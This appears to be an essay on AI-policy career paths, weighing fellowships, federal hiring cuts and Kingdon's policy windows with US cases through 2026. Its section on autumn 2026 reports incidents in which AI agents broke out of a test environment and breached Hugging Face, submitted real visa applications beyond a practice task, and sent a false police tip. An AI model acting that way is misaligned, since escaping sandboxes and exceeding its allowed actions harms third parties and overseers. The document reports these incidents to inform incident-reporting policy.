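The five had help from Alan Estevez, who had a long career as a defence official before heading the bureau that issued the rule. They also relied on a precedent from 2020, when the first Trump administration used an obscure provision, the foreign direct product rule, to stop companies abroad from supplying Huawei with chips made with American technology. Biden's staff planned to use the provision to restrict a whole country's access to AI chips, and that plan helped inspire its use against Russia in February 2022, months before the chip controls came out.

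Some tightening would probably have come without these five people, since the first Trump administration had already restricted Huawei and China's largest chipmaker, and both parties in Congress wanted more restrictions. Their effect is more likely to have been on how much the rule covered and how early it came. The accounts also come mostly from former officials, who have reason to think the work mattered.

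Four years later, the policy is still in place, but with large exceptions. In August 2025, Trump let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026, a rule replaced presumed denial with case-by-case review for the more powerful H200. By May, the bureau had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Not all of these approvals led to sales, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

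On 16 November 2026, the bureau tightened the controls again. Companies now need a licence to ship chips to any data centre that will give Chinese-headquartered firms remote use of more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. Officials called this "a logical extension of existing controls" (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). They also formally rescinded Biden's last and broadest chip rule, the January 2025 diffusion rule, which nobody had ever enforced.

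The precedent has therefore survived the loss of many of the people who worked on it. The second Trump administration closed the National Security Council directorate that had helped to design the controls, and the bureau lost at least 30% of its staff working on export policy and licences. But in 2026 officials extended the 2022 framework instead of starting again. In June they went further, using export controls to restrict foreign access to an AI model itself.

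### Executive Order 14110

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023, required agencies to write standards for AI and companies to report on the training of their largest models. It was much less the work of newcomers. Bruce Reed led the effort, and *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* says he has been one of the Democratic Party's most consequential policy thinkers for decades. Barack Obama spoke to company leaders, advocates and academics on the White House's behalf, according to Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*.

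Outsiders also contributed. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), summarising a Politico investigation, reports that RAND played a critical part in the drafting. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies that the "influential AI fellows" they had borrowed from outside organisations were shaping policy to benefit their funders. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* points out that ties to a think tank don't prove that it dictated anyone's opinions. Still, Cruz's letters show that a hostile senator thought temporary staff had real influence, and that such influence can attract opponents.

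Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Executive orders stay in force only if later presidents keep them. Most of Biden's senior AI staff went to universities and think tanks, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI policy team*.

One technical choice did last. The order required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and California used the same number in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. The law's drafters might have chosen a similar threshold anyway, but using an existing number avoids a debate over where to set it.

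The federal government has since resumed testing models, using a different method. Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary framework for companies to share models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, guided by a classified test of hacking ability. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes it as a light-touch order, which the administration issued after briefly considering licensing for the most powerful models. Alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model explains the order better than anything Biden's staff left behind.

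### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same week as Biden's order. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser to the president, so she was not new to government either. The institute tested new models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

The Trump administration kept the institute, unlike the order, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

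The US center for AI safety still has a mandate to evaluate models, but not much else about it is secure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that the center has stopped publishing its research. In April 2026 the center lost a director within days of hiring him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the center's parent agency is filling in. Trump's June order gives that agency only a consulting role.

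The centre's staff may have better prospects than the centre itself. In October, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to be closer to where AI decisions are made. Critics fear that this will politicise the testing, while others expect it to bring more prominence and money. Either way, a powerful office now appears to want people who learned to test models in a small, weak one, which fits the argument from trained staff. But the plan covered only three officials and had not yet been carried out.

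The cases partly support the argument. A precedent lasted when both parties wanted it, an office lasted in weakened form, and an order that depended on one president disappeared, except for a number that California used. For a newcomer, this favours work on laws and on powers that either party would use.

### Which routes are too slow

80,000 Hours warns that someone who joins the civil service at the bottom of a department and waits for promotion will have little say for years. A junior civil servant in an office that handles AI directly could have influence sooner if her superiors ask for her views, but she can't count on getting a job in such an office or keeping the same superiors.

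Congressional staff, experts hired into the White House or an agency, and probably state officials can shape a decision within a year or two. However, most of the experts first had to spend time building their expertise outside government. A 23-year-old might work at a think tank for a year or two before applying, or join a congressional office now and build expertise on the job.

This changes the earlier comparison with the analyst, in which the government path could win only if work after 2036 kept about 40% of its assumed value. If the newcomer's effectiveness in 2029–32 were 2.5 instead of 1, the two paths would tie even if nothing after 2036 counted. She would have to be a little more effective than the analyst, who scores 2 in those years. A committee staffer working on an AI bill might manage it, but a junior civil servant in an office that has nothing to do with AI almost certainly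 would not.

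## What became of people who entered AI policy between 2018 and 2024

Stories about people who rose quickly leave out those who tried and gave up. Fellowship programmes and federal hiring drives can provide better evidence, because they have a count of everyone they took in. But each organisation defines success for itself, and most publish their results while recruiting or raising money.

### Horizon fellows

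Since 2022, the Horizon Institute for Public Service has trained experts, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and paid them to work in Washington for up to two years, hosted by Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In a January 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, Horizon said it had placed more than 80 fellows, with another 35 to come that year, and that every fellow had found a host.

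Horizon claims similar success after the fellowship ends. Its call for 2027 applicants, which Binghamton University reposted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, says that over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time roles "in policy and government". The share in government could be lower, because policy roles include jobs at think tanks. Two of Horizon's hosts, the Carnegie Endowment and the Foundation for American Innovation, are think tanks. If 46 of 50 alumni worked in policy or government, 20 of them at think tanks, Horizon could truthfully report 92%, although only 26 of the 50, or 52%, would be in government.

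The definition suits Horizon's purpose. According to the job advert, its core goal is to maximise the number of career transitions into technology policy work, wherever that work happens. But the call doesn't separate government jobs from others, so it doesn't show whether the fellowship leads into government.

The number of alumni is also small. In 2025, Horizon put it at "dozens", since many of the people it had placed were still on their fellowships. If there were 40, each person would account for 2.5 percentage points of any reported rate. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation for donors, reported that 100% of fellows had stayed in policy or public service after finishing, when Horizon had placed a little over 50 people. All of the several fellows interviewed for the evaluation felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter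 public service. Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to donors but thought it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on careers with confidence.

Horizon also chooses people who are likely to stay. Its cofounder, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he looks for people willing to live on public-sector salaries long term, and avoids paying so much that he attracts people who aren't. This is sensible for a programme that wants its alumni to stay, but it also means that some of them would probably have entered policy without it.

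Horizon would place the 23-year-old at a think tank first. It treats applicants with less than three years of full-time work and no PhD as junior fellows, who can't take placements in Congress or the executive branch. Junior fellowships last six months and have a base salary of $78,000. Applications for 2027 closed in August 2026, so if Horizon keeps to the same calendar, she could start in summer 2028.

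### TechCongress fellows

TechCongress, a nonprofit, has placed technologists in congressional offices as advisers for a year at a time since 2015. It began with two fellows and placed 15 in January 2026. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 130 fellows through December 2025, of whom 35 (27%) had become full-time congressional staff. It isn't clear whether the 35 include people who have since left Congress.

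TechCongress separately reports that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector, which includes federal agencies as well as Congress. If that figure and the count of 35 in Congress described the same 130 people, about 50 would work in the public sector outside Congress. However, the two-thirds may refer to an earlier, smaller group.

Horizon counts fellows who take permanent jobs at think tanks as successes, but neither of TechCongress's figures includes fellows who take such jobs. The figures therefore don't show that TechCongress is less successful than Horizon.

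Many of the 35 also cover AI as one subject among several, if at all. Five fellows moved into staff jobs in 2025. Connor Sandagata became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, and covers AI, export controls and data-centre permits. Rahul Hebbar took on export controls for emerging technology at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. But Joshua Chavez covers defence technology, cybersecurity, telecommunications and trade for a Republican House member. Aleena Khan explains in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that TechCongress has also recruited journalists, geneticists and public health researchers.

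Khan, who works on recruitment there, wants the fellowship to let people find out whether policy is right for them. An engineer who spends a year in Congress, dislikes it and returns to engineering has found this out for much less than a two-year degree would cost, though she would count as a loss in a retention figure.

### Early staff at CSET and GovAI

Research organisations are harder to assess because they hire people to do research and don't promise to place them anywhere. Someone still at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) seven years after it opened could be a success, and so could someone who left for the White House after two years. The same is true of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford and whose alumni include short-term fellows and long-serving staff.

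CSET's best-known early staff, including Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan, joined the Biden administration and worked on the chip controls. That work made them well known, so we can't use their careers to estimate how often CSET's early employees reached similar positions. To find out, someone would have to trace everyone on the full 2019 and 2020 staff lists. They would also have to trace GovAI's alumni, after deciding whether to count people who spent only a few months there.

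Even those lists would leave out people who tried to enter AI policy in the same years as Buchanan and Khan but gave up at the hiring stage, and no one's figures include them. By Zwetsloot's account, many applicants to CSET in 2019 knew the technology well but had no policy experience, and he found it risky to hire them. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technologists and introduce them to others, but knew of few programmes to send them to.

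### How many would have entered government anyway

Horizon and TechCongress don't compare their fellows with similar people who never took part, so their figures can't show what difference the fellowships made. The best evidence on that comes from fellowships unrelated to AI. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), a Harvard study, followed 17 cohorts of applicants to four American programmes: Foster America, Govern For America, the Presidential Management Fellows Program and the Public Rights Project. It compared fellows with applicants who reached the last stage of selection but received no offer or no placement.

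The sample was 2,141 people. Their career histories came from Revelio Labs, which compiles data from public professional profiles, and covered the ten years before each person applied and up to nine years after. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the finalists' change from the fellows' change to remove anything that affected both groups equally, such as a hiring freeze. For example, if the share working in government rose from 20% before the programme to 80% after it among fellows, and from 20% to 50% among finalists, the estimated effect would be 60 minus 30, or 30 percentage points.

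The estimated gap between fellows and finalists was 30 points in the year immediately after the fellowship. It then shrank but remained statistically significant for at least eight years from the start of the programme. Fellows were no more likely than finalists to be employed or studying, so the programmes changed where people worked. Finalists were more likely to work in education or academia (by 12 points), professional services such as consulting (7 points) or other private companies (6 points). The peer-reviewed version by Sciepura, Wall and Linos (2025) gives the same estimate.

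However, 57% of the finalists who missed out on a fellowship also worked in government at some point after the fellowship period.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 Horizon alumni were in government a year after finishing, which is a generous assumption, and that the fellowship raised that share by 30 percentage points. Then 60 of the 90 would have been there without it, and the fellowship would account for a third of those placements. The real effect could be larger, because Horizon recruits scientists and engineers who might otherwise never have applied for a policy job. It could also be smaller, because some alumni go to think tanks, which people can join without going through federal hiring.

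The 30-point figure may be too high. A programme might reject a finalist for the same reasons an agency would, such as a poor interview or lukewarm interest in public service. Comparing each person's career before and after selection accounts for differences that stay constant, but not for those that only begin to matter when people start applying for government jobs. Public profiles also miss people who don't disclose where they work, such as some in national security.

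Linos and her colleagues measured where the fellows ended up, not how much more they contributed than the next applicant would have. That comparison matters less during a Horizon placement, because Horizon pays the salary and the host gains someone it might not have been able to afford. It matters more afterwards, when the fellow competes for ordinary posts like anyone else.

Linos thinks the main obstacle for young people is access, not motivation. She and her colleagues cite figures showing that federal hiring takes 98 days on average, more than twice as long as in the private sector, whereas fellows apply once and usually join with a group of peers. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, she said the Trump administration had closed one of the four programmes she studied, the Presidential Management Fellows. The finding that the effect lasted eight years therefore comes partly from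 a programme that no longer exists, and from a period when federal jobs were more secure.

### The 2025 cuts

Biden's October 2023 executive order started a hiring drive called the National AI Talent Surge. Agencies had hired over 150 people "into AI and AI-enabling roles" by April 2024, according to the government's progress report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*. Lawfare reported that the White House counted 250 by October 2024 and that officials planned to hire more than 500 others by September 2025. Most of the recruits seem to have worked with AI rather than on AI policy. They tried to cut waiting times at Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care.

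Most of the AI experts hired under Biden were gone from the federal government within months of Trump's second inauguration, former officials told TIME (Bennett, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, April 2025). Angelica Quirarte, who had helped hire about 250 of them, guessed that about 10% were still there. She had already left herself, so the true share could easily have been 5% or 20%.

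Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) caused much of the loss by dismissing staff who were on probation or had fixed-term contracts. Federal employees are normally on probation for at least the first year in a new post and have little protection against dismissal during that time, so the cuts fell heavily on recent recruits, regardless of performance. DOGE also absorbed the US Digital Service and closed 18F, an office that helped agencies build online services.

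Even long service didn't always protect people from dismissal. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 142 people in a special recruitment scheme for experts, and CBS News quoted an estimate that close to 99% were on probation. The agency didn't disclose how many it dismissed. Shaw, one of the first recruits, had 12 years of government service, two master's degrees and a new doctorate, and had expected to be well positioned to stay. Many AI recruits were just as exposed as these cybersecurity experts.

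The AI Safety Institute lost fewer people in the first round of cuts than its supporters feared. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was preparing to cut 497 people, which would leave the institute "gutted". Two weeks later, Axios confirmed that the agency had dismissed 73 probationary staff. Of these, 42 worked on the CHIPS Act's semiconductor programmes, and none were technical staff. By then, however, the institute had already lost its director, and its staff had missed the AI summit in Paris.

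By March 2026, the Trump administration had fired, laid off or bought out more than 387,000 federal employees and was hiring again, according to The Daily Record's *After slashing federal jobs, Trump administration ramps up hiring* (2026). The US Digital Corps, a two-year federal fellowship for early-career technologists, survived throughout, and its director, Chris Kuang, wrote that its 2026 graduating class was its largest ever. We can't tell from the size of the class how many fellows left before finishing.

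Some of those who left stayed close to policy. Georgetown University and the Federation of American Scientists created fellowships for nine former federal officials (Beeck Center, *Georgetown University Tech & Society and Federation of American Scientists Launch Fellowships*). Others joined AI companies. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped plan the chip controls, went to Anthropic. Axios expected private-sector demand for technologists' skills to make some of them reluctant to return.

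The results for each route look very different side by side, partly because of the definitions:

| Route | People | Reported result | What counts as success | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | More than 80 placed by January 2026 | Over 90% of alumni | Full-time role in policy or government, including think tanks | Horizon |
| TechCongress | 130 placed by December 2025 | 35 people (27%) | Full-time job on congressional staff | TechCongress |
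| TechCongress | Not stated | Over two-thirds | Staying in the public sector | TechCongress |
| AI Talent Surge | About 250 hired | About 10% remaining in April 2025 | Still working for the federal government | Quirarte, a former official |
| Four non-AI fellowships | 2,141 fellows and finalists | 30 points higher than finalists | Any federal, state or local government job in the year after | Linos and colleagues |

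The earlier calculation for the 23-year-old's ten-year climb assumed that a steady 5% of people leave each year, but in 2025 departures came in a burst after an election. The 387,000 departures were roughly one in six of the federal civilian workforce. If she joined the civil service in mid-2029 and reached a senior post in 2039, she would work through the inaugurations of January 2033 and January 2037. If each inauguration brought cuts on that scale and she faced the average risk, she would have a 69% chance of keeping her job through both rounds.

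In the earlier illustration, the ladder beat the analyst's job only if she had at least a 40% chance of reaching the senior post, even when late work kept its full value. With a 69% chance of surviving the cuts, she would need a 58% chance of promotion if she stayed. It is pessimistic to assume that every new president will cut as deeply as Trump did in 2025, and some people who lose their posts will return. But a specialist in a subject that the next president dislikes would face a higher risk than average.

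### Five careers

Zwetsloot was studying for a PhD in political science when he became convinced that AI might have a big impact on society. He worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, then helped to launch CSET and ran its research on the AI workforce. In 2022, Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, gave almost $3 million for the first class of fellows, and he then turned the fellowship into an independent organisation. None of these jobs was in government. His influence on policy comes mostly through the people he has placed in government, and it depends on how many of them would have got in without him.

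Victoria Houed applied to TechCongress in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection. Through the one-year fellowship, she ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House, which was "not part of my plan at all", she told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026). Few junior posts in Washington are closer to power, and she got there without working her way up, but another applicant couldn't plan on the same placement.

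Elizabeth Kelly became the AI Safety Institute's first director in early 2024. In a year there, she oversaw its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and began working with similar bodies abroad. She left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role*, 2025) and later joined Anthropic. The testing she started continued after she left, under an administration that revoked most of the policy around it.

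Quirarte had more reason than most to expect a long career in government. She had held senior roles in California under different administrations and had run a nonprofit effort that recruited hundreds of technologists for public service. She planned to stay under Trump because she considered most of her work non-political, but she resigned after 23 days. "You're operating out of fear," she told Bennett. In October 2024, her record of about 250 experts hired in under a year would have looked like one of the best in the field. Six months later, she estimated that about 25 of them were left.

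Collin Burns belongs to a later cohort, but his case shows a risk that people who entered earlier also face. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Burns lost his job as director of the renamed institute within days in April 2026, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Under another president, experience at a leading AI company might have been ideal preparation for testing such companies' models. Fall, his successor, had served in the first Trump administration, which presumably made him easier to trust, but he didn't last long either.

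### Staying in government and changing what happens with AI

Programmes like to report retention because they can measure it by emailing their alumni. But someone can stay in government for eight years without affecting any decision about AI. One member of Horizon's first class filled a critical role in a new office at the health department, helping to run its programme of free COVID tests and masks. This work was useful and counted towards Horizon's placements, but it had no bearing on AI. Zwetsloot expects many of the benefits to be "more nebulous and long-term", with enough people on hand to give policymakers informed answers about technology. He may be right, but the 90% figure doesn't measure whether policymakers ask for those answers.

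How much retention matters also depends on when transformative AI arrives. If companies automate AI research by 2029, it matters little whether a fellow who started in 2027 is still in government in 2035. Her work during the fellowship and the year after it matters much more. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, the effect that Linos and her colleagues found after eight years is far more relevant, and so is its decline.

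In 2018, when TechCongress had taken only three classes of fellows, its founder, Travis Moore, sought an evaluation of how successfully they had contributed to the substance of their offices' work on technology, according to the resulting report for TechCongress. The largest class had six people, too few to support firm conclusions, but the fellows' contribution was a better thing to measure than retention. A stronger test would list the bills, rules and reports that each fellow and finalist worked on, and ask their colleagues what would have been different without them.

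Even that test wouldn't show whether the changes were good. Neither Horizon nor TechCongress takes positions on policy, and their fellows work for whoever hosts them. Of the five TechCongress fellows who became staffers in 2025, Sandagata advises a Republican senator on AI, and Dhruv Kathuria covers emerging technology for Jan Schakowsky, a Democrat in the House. If the two offices take opposite sides on an AI bill and the advisers are equally persuasive, their effects could cancel out, and both would still count as successes in TechCongress's figures.

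## Sudden openings after a crisis

Retention figures matter less if most influence comes in short bursts. A fellow who spent three quiet years in an agency could justify them in a single month if an AI system did serious damage and she was there with something useful to offer. On this view, even a short policy career is worthwhile if it puts someone in a position to help when a crisis comes.

### How policy windows work

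The idea comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government. He described three streams that run mostly independently. In the first, people notice problems, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. In the second, specialists work out proposals, criticise one another's ideas and slowly get colleagues used to them. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

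A policy window is a short period in which officials can adopt a measure that was politically impossible before. It opens when a new problem appears or the politics change. Before it closes, somebody has to connect the problem, a proposed solution and the politics. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They usually had their proposal first and then waited for a problem it could plausibly solve. People who started drafting after a disaster were generally too late, because officials soon felt they had dealt with the matter or the public lost interest.

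Kingdon thought successful policy entrepreneurs needed a claim to a hearing, which could come from expertise, speaking for other people or a position of authority. They also needed political connections or negotiating skill, and above all persistence. A 23-year-old could acquire the expertise in a year or two, but the connections would probably take longer.

He also found that presidents, their appointees and members of Congress do most to decide which problems get attention. Researchers, career officials and congressional staff, whom few voters have heard of, do more to decide which solutions are available. A newcomer can join the second group much sooner than the first.

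### Being ready to mobilise

Carrick Flynn, who worked on AI governance at Oxford, applied a similar idea to AI careers in 2017. He thought the field's main questions were still too tangled for most newcomers to help with. He advised people without the unusual talents needed to untangle them to build their skills and seek influential positions. Depending on how long the untangling took and how fast AI developed, there might be "a very narrow window of time" in which the world needed many skilled, altruistic people to mobilise, so he considered it extremely valuable to be ready to act at short notice.

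Someone could have followed Flynn's advice by taking a degree and working their way up through policy jobs. In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum writer who contrasted two ways of planning a career largely agreed with Flynn about policy windows, but argued against long preparation because they thought less time was left. The writer thought windows might now open as often as once a month. Washington was discussing ideas that people would have laughed at four months earlier, so a proposal that failed in March might succeed in August.

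### Who shaped the early response to COVID

The August writer compared the coming years of AI policy with March 2020. The writer argued that some of the people who mattered most then had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. In the writer's view, they were not necessarily the most credentialed epidemiologists.

The first group includes Anthony Fauci, who had run the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases since 1984, and Deborah Birx, who had led the American programme against AIDS abroad before the White House brought her in to coordinate its response in late February 2020. It also includes Robert Kadlec, the health department's head of emergency preparedness, who held a post created by a 2006 law that he had helped to write as a Senate staffer. His early staff work proved useful in a later crisis,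 although he was already an experienced military doctor when he did it.

Some outsiders also had great influence, but they were already established in their fields. On 16 March, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Ministers took notice partly because the group had been modelling epidemics for the British government for almost twenty years. Moncef Slaoui, whom the White House chose to lead its vaccine programme, had run the vaccine business of the drug company GSK.

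Some of the people who pushed for early COVID-19 restrictions worked outside public health. Matthew Pottinger, the US deputy national security adviser, pressed early for limits on travel from China. He had covered the SARS outbreak there as a journalist, but he did not have a public health job in 2020. In London, the prime minister's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, and a data scientist he worked with, Ben Warner, pushed for a lockdown without any background in epidemiology. Pottinger and Cummings could both get their views to the head of government within hours, access that a newcomer would be unlikely to have.

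The clearest test of staffing a crisis response with young, available people went badly. In March 2020, Jared Kushner's team recruited young volunteers, largely from investment and consulting firms, to find masks and other protective equipment. One of them, Max Kennedy, then 26, complained to Congress that the volunteers had almost no experience buying medical supplies.

People who had prepared but lacked an influential position did little better at first. President Obama's staff left their successors a 69-page guide to handling a pandemic, which the Trump White House largely ignored. Michael Lewis's *The Premonition* (2021) tells the story of Carter Mecher, a doctor at the Department of Veterans Affairs who had helped to plan school closures and similar measures under George W. Bush. Mecher spent weeks in early 2020 urging colleagues to use them. The White House recommended such measures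 in mid-March, but Mecher had little say over the timing.

These cases come from journalists' accounts of a few people in two countries, so they can't show how often junior staff made a difference. They support the writer's point that the best credentials weren't essential, but they give much less support to the idea that someone with neither expertise nor access can become useful once a crisis starts.

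### The chance of meeting a window

Suppose windows open at random, once every two years on average, and the 23-year-old plans for the next five years. If she holds a relevant post throughout, the chance that at least one window opens while she is in it is 1 − e^(−5/2), or 92%. If she trains for two years and then works for three, the chance is 1 − e^(−3/2), or 78%.

Training lowers her chance of meeting at least one window by only 14 percentage points, and it may leave her better able to use one. But this comparison leaves out how many windows she meets, which averages 2.5 in five years of work and 1.5 in three. If each window is a separate chance to have influence, training must make her 67% more likely to use each one to make up for the windows she misses. If her chance of using a window is 10% without training and 20% with it, her chance of using at least one over the five years is 22%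 without training and 26% with it.

The required increase is smaller if training works like a licence, so that a person can use either every window she meets or none. Training then needs to make her only 18% more likely to be able to use them. In real cases, the required increase is probably between 18% and 67%.

The two-year average is an assumption. Washington acted five times between October 2022 and October 2026, with the chip export controls, Biden's executive order, Trump's AI Action Plan, the June 2026 order on testing models and the measures described below. The last two came only four months apart. Clustering lowers the chance of meeting at least one window. If windows came in pairs, with one pair every four years on average, the chance would be 71% for the person who starts work at once and 53% for the person who trains.

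She also could not use many of the windows, because they would concern another subject or open while a party that would not hire her was in charge. If only one in five suited her, the chances would fall to 39% and 26%. She can raise that fraction by working on a subject likely to come up in several kinds of crisis, such as how companies report accidents.

A student could still take leave when a window opens, as Levin did, though she would arrive after people who were already at work.

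### The autumn of 2026

AI incidents quickly filled Kingdon's problem stream in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of this and similar incidents only through independent research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation.

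More cases emerged in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

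The politics had changed too, and AI was a volatile issue in November's midterm elections. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes widespread opposition to data centres, fear of job losses and alarm that humans might lose control of AI. Trump still rejected calls for more regulation, saying it would hinder the United States in competing with China.

This combination favoured voluntary commitments over legislation. Members of both parties had introduced bills to require independent audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to shut dangerous systems down. According to Tam, in *United States*, none had become law by late November. The president was willing to accept a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Under it, company leaders agreed to let outside auditors assess the safety of their systems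 and to meet regularly to set best practices.

The next step surprised outsiders. On the morning of the accord, Gold (2026) reported in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* that it was unclear whether naming an AI czar and forming a task force were still White House priorities. Five days later, Trump named a czar and formed a task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the leaders of the new Super Intelligence Force, which would report to Trump and his chief of staff. The force held its first formal meeting on 15 October, about three months after the Hugging Face attack.

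| Person | Task | Government post already held | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Chair | Director of national intelligence | Chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission; US attorney in New York |
| Emil Michael | Incident reporting and response | Pentagon technology chief | Chief business officer of Uber |
| Scott Kupor | Critical infrastructure | Head of the federal personnel agency | Managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |
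| Andrew Ferguson | Law enforcement and responsibility | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | Solicitor general of Virginia; chief counsel to Senator Mitch McConnell |
| David Sacks | Study of AI's risks | None | Trump's previous AI czar |

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes the group's tasks, and Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* covers most of its leaders' earlier careers. All four leaders were already senior officials when the task force was created, so the White House could fill its top posts in days. None had made a career in AI policy. Clayton was fairly new to his post, since his Senate confirmation hearing was in July. Only Ferguson had risen partly through congressional staff work, the route most like the ones open to the 23-year-old.

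The people brought in from outside had also worked in government before. Besides Sacks, Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* reports that two officials already at the department would lead its own task force, announced on 5 November.

The backgrounds of the people involved seem to have affected the policy. Clayton said he expected AI governance to develop through dialogue, and pointed to the risk-management models of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair. Someone who had spent a career in aviation safety or nuclear inspection might have started from different models.

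### The people who had a draft ready

Less prominent officials also had an opening, and some were prepared for it. On 16 October, the day after the task force first met, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. Three agencies can't write and agree on such a document overnight, so their staff must have started it before the meeting.

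According to Hoefer, the document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The definition excludes attacks in which a person tricks the agent into misbehaving. The document also defines a near-miss, sets up channels for reporting both to the agencies, and calls on developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

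If Congress later requires reporting, its staff could easily borrow these definitions, much as California used a number from Biden's revoked order. The wording may therefore still matter after the White House's 120-day task force ends.

Researchers had argued for years that governments should learn from AI accidents and near-misses, and GovAI recommended extending reporting to near-misses. There is no evidence that the agencies took the idea from GovAI in particular, but the sequence fits Kingdon's account of specialists working on a solution until a problem makes officials want it. Junior analysts can also do this sort of work. News reports name the heads of task forces but almost never the people who draft definitions, so the table above probably understates how open the autumn was to newcomers.

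### Horizon's Rapid Response Fellowship

The best evidence on whom agencies wanted comes from a recruiter. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) sets out the terms of the accelerated fellowship that Horizon announced in June. Applications were open by 3 July, about a week before the Hugging Face attack, so the fellowship was a response to earlier alarm about what the newest models could do.

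Horizon's fellowship places people full-time in executive branch offices that work on AI security. Most fellows would have two to six or more years of relevant experience and earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows, with ten to fifteen or more years, would start at $250,000. Applicants must be US citizens. Horizon wants fellows who can be useful "from day one" and prefers people who have held a security clearance, because they can start sooner.

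Horizon has also added a senior level to its regular fellowship. According to Binghamton University's copy of the 2027 call, senior fellows typically have at least twelve years of full-time work experience and might lead a team or advise senior decision-makers.

The 23-year-old could not have competed for the rapid fellowship in July 2026. If she starts work on AI policy in January 2027, she would reach the usual minimum of two years' relevant work experience in January 2029. If she works for eight months and then takes the degree, she would reach it in autumn 2030, unless Horizon counted some of her study. Horizon accepts self-taught expertise, so a good publication record might help her, but she would still need relevant work experience.

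An ordinary job in a relevant office may therefore put her in a position to work on the next emergency by giving her experience, contacts and perhaps a clearance. A two-year master's provides some contacts and knowledge but normally no clearance, unless she gets one through an internship.

### Crises favour senior people

Events in autumn 2026 support a serious objection to the reply. A president who needs people in a hurry picks those he already knows, and most of them are senior. If junior people rarely get to use these openings, a short career will usually end without a chance to use one.

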